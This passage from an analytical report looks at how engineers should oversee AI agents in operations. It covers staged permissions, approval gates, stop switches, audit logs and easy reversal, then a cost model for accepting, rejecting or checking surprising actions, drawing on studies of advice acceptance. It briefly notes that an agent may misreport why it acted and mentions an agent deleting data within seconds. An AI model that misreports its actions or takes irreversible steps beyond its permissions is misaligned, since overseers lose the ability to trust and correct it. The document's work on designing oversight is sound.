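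A team can then extend an agent's permissions in stages. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) proposes four, with a numerical test for each promotion.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Test for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Summarise and suggest | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations |
| Act with approval | Roll back a release after a person agrees | 90% agreement with people over 50 actions |
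| Act within limits | Roll back a release that has reached at most 20% of traffic | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments |
| Act independently | Act under continuous audit, with a switch to stop it | None |

These tests are better than promoting an agent on a hunch, but the samples are small. An agent that is right only 75% of the time has about a one in ten chance of getting at least 26 of 30 recommendations right. One that breaks a policy in 1% of deployments has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation. The second test also rewards agreement with people, so an agent that often proposed better but unexpected actions could fail it.

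Promotion should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that could run a whole data repair by itself, but whose organisation still has a person approve the consequential steps. The organisation can widen or narrow the agent's permissions without reassessing its ability. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), on cloud networks, recommends starting with frequent, simple incidents, because a single visible failure can destroy trust that took months to build.

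Requiring approval gives engineers time to question an odd action, provided they examine it. AWS describes a setup in which an agent writes a fix on a separate copy of the code, labelled so people can trace it to the agent's run, and a person approves the fix before it goes live. But an engineer woken at night may approve a fix because they are tired or rushed. Dhandala's company has 22 engineers who release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so the person approving a fix at 3 a.m. may never have seen the code it changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that checking a change must take less effort than accepting it unchecked, and warns that a change that is easy to approve can look as if someone has verified it.

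After a year of running its own agent, Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft reports that restrictions alone are not enough, because an agent needs some authority to finish useful work. Teams could require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or affect many customers. Engineers would then get fewer requests, each worth checking carefully.

Announcing actions takes little effort by comparison. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes a software company's three agents, which take an alert through to a proposed fix and each post their work below the original alert. A useful announcement would include what the agent changed, when and why, and how to undo it. If an action can wait, the agent should announce it before acting. It should also add the action to whatever list of changes responders consult, since an engineer who has just woken up may not read the whole conversation.

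Logs help when an announcement is missing or wrong. Google wants agents to show their reasoning and record their actions so that people can audit each decision. The record of commands matters most during an outage, because an agent may explain the cause wrongly even when the log correctly shows what it did.

When a release is easy to reverse, a team can skip some of the investigation. Palcuie says that if Claude identifies a recent release as a possible cause and rolling it back is easy, the team should do so and see whether the errors fall. Some companies automate this. According to paddo, Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases after they failed a check. Stripe did not say how many were false alarms, but wrongly reversing a release usually only delays it. Releasing a change to a small share of users first also limits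 the harm while the team watches for problems.

Teams have to build these controls before an outage, because a switch that stops an agent is of little use if someone has to write and release it during one. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and others can be undone only with preparation. For database changes, paddo advises adding the new structure before removing the old one, and keeping both until the team is sure. A hosting company could similarly hold deleted volumes for a day before erasing them, which would have given Crane 24 hours to object at PocketOS instead of nine seconds.

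## The time cost of checking a surprising action

An engineer who finds that an agent has restarted a server for no obvious reason can accept the restart, reverse it, or check whether it was right before deciding. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how long the check takes. In a simple model of this choice, an operator can be right to reject surprising actions even when most of them would have worked.

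### Accept, reject or investigate

Suppose a right action saves *B* minutes compared with rejecting it, and a wrong one costs *L* minutes. A check takes *c* minutes and always finds the truth, after which the operator keeps a right action and rejects a wrong one. Let *q* be the chance that an action is right, given that it surprised the operator. On average,

- accepting is worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*,
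- investigating is worth *qB* − *c*,
- rejecting is worth 0.

Let *q* be the probability that a surprising action is correct. Compared with rejecting the action, accepting it saves the operator time *B* if it is correct and loses time *L* if it is wrong. Checking takes time *c* and shows whether the action is correct. Accepting is better than rejecting when *q* > *L*/(*B* + *L*). Checking is better than rejecting when *q* > *c*/*B*, because the expected time saved exceeds the time spent checking. Accepting is better than checking when *q* > 1 − *c*/*L*, because checking takes more time than it is expected to save by preventing mistakes.

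An operator should therefore reject actions that are unlikely to be right, accept those that are very likely to be right and investigate those in between. But there are cases in between only if *c*/*B* is less than 1 − *c*/*L*, which means

*c* < *BL*/(*B* + *L*).

If a check takes longer than a certain threshold, investigating is never the best choice, however unsure the operator is. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) derives the same thresholds for researchers deciding from an author's reputation whether to ignore, verify or trust a paper.

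### An invented example

Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, and its operator is surprised by 80% of its wrong actions and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 980 are right, and 98 of these surprise the operator. The other 20 are wrong, and 16 of these surprise the operator. So 98 of the 114 surprising actions are right, or about 86%, compared with 882 of the 886 unsurprising ones, or about 99.5%.

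Suppose a right action saves 10 minutes, a wrong one loses 300, and a check takes 20. Accepting an action without checking saves time on average only if the action is more than 300/310, or 96.8%, likely to be right. Checking can be the best choice only if it takes less than 9.7 minutes, so a 20-minute check is too slow for any action. The operator should therefore accept the expected actions, which meet the 96.8% threshold, and reject all the surprising ones, which fall below it.

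Over 100 actions, rejecting every surprising action unchecked and accepting the rest saves 882 minutes on right actions and loses 120 on the few wrong ones that look normal, a net saving of 762 minutes. Investigating every surprising action would save 632 minutes, and accepting everything would save 380. If a check took only 5 minutes, investigating would save the most, at 803 minutes.

When an operator rejects every surprising action, 86% of the rejected actions would have worked. Accepting them would still have lost the operation 382 minutes per 100 actions, because a mistake loses 30 times as much time as a right action saves. A manager who saw only how many of the rejected actions would have worked might mistake the operator's caution for prejudice against the system. In the two-option calculation at the start of the report, both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, so accepting the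 system's choice made sense even when it had only a 68% chance of being right.

This operator also rejects good and bad surprising actions at the same rate, so the strong claim that quality makes no difference is true for them. They do this because telling the two apart takes too long, and they would behave differently if it were faster.

### Quality, checking time and reversal

The table shows the minutes saved per 100 actions in the original example and after three separate improvements.

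| | Original example | System right 99% of the time | Check takes 5 minutes | Mistake costs 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 380 | 690 | 380 | 920 |
| Reject surprising actions | 762 | 831 | 762 | 870 |
| Investigate surprising actions | 632 | 716 | 803 | 740 |

Halving the system's errors saves time but does not change the operator's best choice. A surprising action is now right 93% of the time, still below the 96.8% at which accepting it becomes the better choice. Rejections fall only from 11.4 to 10.7 per 100 actions, so a developer who had halved the errors could easily believe that operators don't care about quality. The system would have to be right about 99.6% of the time overall before operators would do better to accept its surprising actions.

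Investigating a surprising action is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 8.6 minutes, so cutting the check from 20 minutes to 10 would make no difference. Training could help more. If it reduced the share of right actions that look unexpected to 5%, without changing the share of wrong actions that do, rejecting the surprising ones would save 811 minutes, slightly more than the five-minute check does.

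Making actions easier to reverse has the largest effect on which policy is best. If operators lose less than about 61 minutes to a mistake, accepting surprising actions is better than rejecting them. If they lose only 30 minutes, accepting everything is even better than a five-minute check, which would save 911 minutes. But an undo button reduces the time lost only if someone notices the mistake in time.

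### Reasonable rejection and bias

Whether a rejection is reasonable depends partly on how much the operator's surprise reveals. Bayes' rule gives

odds after surprise = odds before × (share of right actions that surprise) / (share of wrong actions that surprise).

In the example, the odds that an action is right start at 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. An experienced employee's surprise multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, which leaves about 6 to 1. Suppose that 30% of the right actions and 40% of the wrong ones look odd to a new employee. Surprise then lowers the odds only to about 37 to 1, so a surprising action is still 97% likely to be right. The new employee should accept actions that an experienced colleague should reject. Rejecting them would be a bias, because it would treat an inexperienced person's surprise as expert evidence.

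Radiology has data on how often a machine is wrong when experts disagree with it, because researchers can establish afterwards what a scan showed. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with a bone disease that causes frequent fractures. When at least five radiologists contradicted the software, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. A single radiologist's disagreement would be weaker evidence, because several experts who agree are more reliable than one.

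*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study of mammograms in Singapore, reports that the AI was right in about 55% of the readings where it disagreed with consultants and in 67% of those where it disagreed with junior residents.

The direction of the disagreement mattered even more. The AI was right 67% of the time when it flagged a cancer that a consultant had not seen, but only 20% of the time when it cleared an image that a consultant had flagged. A consultant who often accepted the AI's unexpected alarms but rejected its unexpected all-clears would look inconsistent in a log, but would be following the evidence. These rates would not apply to ordinary screening. Cancer was present in more than a tenth of the study's readings, and where it is rarer, a larger share of the AI's alarms would be false.

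Some rejection of AI advice comes from faulty reasoning. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two can rest on the same evidence. The second mistake makes people too confident when the AI agrees with them.

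A surprising action can also change how much an operator trusts the system. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a rational person, unsure how good a source is, whose trust rises after a message only if the good source was more likely than the alternative to send it. Suppose an operator thinks a system is equally likely to be right 98% or 99.9% of the time. With the surprise rates from the example, 11.4% of the weaker system's actions are surprising, compared with 10.1% of the better one's. One surprise should therefore lower the operator's belief that they have the better system only from 50% to 47%, while one confirmed mistake should lower it to about 5%. Algorithm aversion, which follows errors people have seen, can therefore sometimes be reasonable, but dismissing a system after a single unexplained surprise would be an overreaction.

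### Imperfect checks and scarce time

Real checks miss things. If a check catches only a share *η* of wrong actions, investigating is worth

*qB* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *η*)*L* − *c*.

In the example with a five-minute check, the saving falls from 803 to 755 minutes if the check catches 90% of wrong actions instead of all of them. Rejecting surprising actions is then slightly better, because it saves 762 minutes.

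A check can also cast doubt on a right action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies when AI agents should verify stored information before using it, proves that a check is worthless if its result would not change the decision. Suppose a free check gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, whether the action is right or wrong. A surprising action that passes is 96% likely to be right, just short of the 96.8% needed to accept it. The operator should reject the action whether or not it passes, so the check is worthless even though it is free.

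Operators can choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a process that catches obvious errors first and then takes increasing time and effort, because the person may have to repeat the work or consult a specialist. For an on-call engineer, establishing the cause takes longer than confirming a correlation in the logs.

Under time pressure, every minute spent checking is taken from other work. At 1,000 actions a day, the system in the example would produce 114 surprises, and checking each for five minutes would take nine and a half hours. In Kuhle's model, readers' attention is fixed while the number of papers grows. As attention becomes scarcer, readers ignore more papers by less reputable authors and trust more papers by established ones without checking them.

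The same reasoning could reconcile two findings from earlier sections that seem contradictory. Under heavy load, the operators in the 1972 observation overrode the computer more, while the Shannon controllers accepted more advice. A busy operator who stops checking should accept or reject by default, depending on which is better without a check. At Shannon, the researchers had told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, so accepting was the safer default. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody measured what the 1972 operators stood to lose.

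### Who pays for a mistake

The model so far includes only the operation's time, but operators may also face personal consequences for a mistake. In the earlier case where easy reversal reduces the time lost to a mistake to 30 minutes, the operation saves time on average by accepting any action that is more than 75% likely to be right. If the operator dreads being blamed for accepting a wrong action as much as losing another 100 minutes, the operator's own threshold is 130/140, or 93%. The operator will therefore reject surprising actions, which are 86% likely to be right, and the operation will lose 50 minutes per 100 actions. Making reversal even easier would not change this as long as the blame stayed the same.

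Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, apply similar reasoning to the decision to use an AI at all. In their illustrative example, AI that reads medical images leads clinicians to find cancer in 2.5% of patients whose cancer they would otherwise have missed, and to miss cancer in 1% whose cancer they would otherwise have found. Counting only the results of the diagnoses, using the AI is worth 0.40 units per patient, compared with 0.18 for clinicians working alone.

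Lehner and Yeo then add blame and credit. They assume that reviewers discover 80% of the misses the AI causes, since missed cancers often lead to an investigation, but only 1% of its extra finds. They give each discovered miss a penalty three times as large as the harm of the miss. For the clinic deciding whether to use the AI, the value of using it falls to 0.152, so the clinic is better off without it even though it helps patients. The researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, and nearly all of the fall comes from the penalty for misses in 1% of patients.

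Their simulations suggest that a clinic could avoid much of the problem by having clinicians accept the AI's confident cancer findings but never rely on it to rule cancer out. With this approach, the harm from blame almost disappeared and patients still benefited. Letting clinicians consult the AI's explanations in uncertain cases improved diagnoses further but brought back the blame, because clinicians sometimes abandoned a correct judgment after reading them. Blame can also make people more likely to accept advice, as the junior surgeon in the trauma study expected.

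### The cost of being contradicted

In the model, rejection also takes no time, but an operator has to stop working, read the message and then find their place again. If this takes three minutes for each surprising action, it adds 34 minutes per 100 actions, whether the operator accepts, rejects or investigates. The interruption therefore doesn't change which choice is best, but it makes the system less useful. If the system asked for approval of all 100 actions, interruptions of 7.6 minutes each would use up all 762 minutes saved.

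Studies of chest X-rays have measured how AI affects reading time, with mixed results. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* measured how long 11 radiologists took to read 18,680 X-rays. When the software found nothing abnormal, they took an average of 10.8 seconds with its results and 13.1 without. When it flagged something, they took about 18.5 seconds either way. In *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, the median reading time rose from 14 to 19 seconds after a hospital network introduced such software. These figures combine cases where the software and the radiologist agreed with cases where they disagreed, so they do not separately measure the time a disagreement adds.

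Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, include that cost when they train an AI adviser. Their method charges a fixed cost *α* each time the AI contradicts the person, whether or not the person gives way. Advice is then worth giving only if

(chance that the person accepts it) × (expected improvement if they do) > *α*.

Suppose a piece of advice takes an operator 12 minutes to consider and saves 40 minutes on average if they follow it. If the operator accepts such advice half the time, giving it saves an average of 20 minutes, which is more than the time spent considering it. If they accept it only a quarter of the time, the average saving falls to 10 minutes, and the advice is not worth giving. The same advice can therefore be worth giving to one operator but not to another.

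The researchers compared their method with a conventional adviser that was trained only for accuracy and gave advice on every case. They used data on heart disease, loans and staff departures, and simulated the human decision-makers. The conventional adviser could leave people worse off than working alone, even when it was more accurate than they were, because the time they spent considering advice that contradicted them outweighed the benefit of better decisions. In one simulation, a doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women but almost equally confident about both. The new method gave 65% of its advice on women, although most patients were men. Because the people were simulated, the results depend on whether they accept advice as real people do. The method also has to learn each person's habits first, which would take data that many workplaces don't have.

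Advice can also lead to worse decisions by making people investigate less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows mathematically that this can happen even when a person rationally weighs whether more information is worth getting. Suppose an engineer without AI would read the logs until 95% sure of the cause. If an AI's diagnosis makes the engineer 90% sure, the remaining five percentage points may not seem worth another half hour. The engineer saves time but makes the wrong decision more often, which benefits the engineer overall but hurts customers if they suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

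### Withholding some of the advice

If every contradiction takes effort to consider, people might accept an AI's advice more readily when it gives advice less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In the study, 455 online participants each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each problem had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they had been right.

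One group received AI advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, then showed them "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. On the last two decisions, both groups received good advice that always differed from their first choice.

| Share accepting the final advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
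|---|---|---|
| People who considered themselves financially skilled | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice helped with the people who resisted it most, the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest. The fall among the others was not statistically significant. Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than made the advice more attractive. When the self-rated experts' first answers were wrong, acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later among those who always received advice, but did not fall in this way among those who sometimes had it withheld.

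The researchers attribute this to effort. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The difference could also come from how they designed the comparison. Where one group got silence, the other got a recommendation for the second good option, even if the participant had already chosen a good one. Such pointless contradictions might irritate a confident person more than the amount of advice does. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but with only 115 self-rated experts they could easily have missed one.

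All the advice was sound, so the experiment could not show whether silence would also make people accept more bad advice. It lasted about 15 minutes, and the "experts" were people who felt competent, regardless of how well they did. Professionals have reacted similarly, though. Wolczynski and colleagues cite *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of radiologists. In two of the three departments studied, radiologists stopped using the AI's results because they found it too burdensome to reconcile them with their own judgment.

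A system could leave out recommendations that would save operators little time even if they were right. It should still report every action it has already taken. It should not withhold advice merely because the advice is surprising, since advice can improve a decision only if it differs from what the operator already intends to do.

### Checks that pay off later

A check that takes more time than it saves today can still be worthwhile if the operator learns from it how far to trust the system. In the earlier example with a 20-minute check and 300-minute mistakes, the operator thinks the system's accuracy is equally likely to be 98% or 99.9%. The operator should accept its surprising actions if its accuracy is 99.9%, because they are then 99.2% likely to be right, but should reject them if its accuracy is 98%.

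Suppose the operator investigates the next 20 surprising actions and all turn out to be right. The better system would produce such a run 85% of the time and the weaker one 5% of the time, so the operator now has good reason to accept surprising actions. If the system is the better one, the operator will have lost about 200 minutes more by checking the 20 actions than by rejecting them. Each surprising action accepted afterwards saves 7.5 minutes on average, so the operator recovers the lost time after 27 more surprises.

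An operator who rejects every surprising action may never find out whether the AI was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. Some assistants were always right and others always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistants 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable assistants persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable ones 38%.

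Participants tended to trust the assistants from the start and to lose that trust when they saw errors. The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier trial got fewer than half right, so participants could rely less on their own knowledge than an operator could. But operators often lack feedback too, and the experiment suggests that they may not learn which systems to trust from experience alone.

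Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists using AI to find blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right. However, the number of scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, so they may have had less time to question the AI.

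The burden of investigating a surprising action also depends on who does it and when. An engineer woken at 3 a.m. does the whole check alone, though the entire team benefits from what the engineer learns. If it is safe, the team could reverse the action at night and have someone investigate in the morning, when spending 20 minutes on it is easier. If that person records the result, the next engineer on call can build on it.
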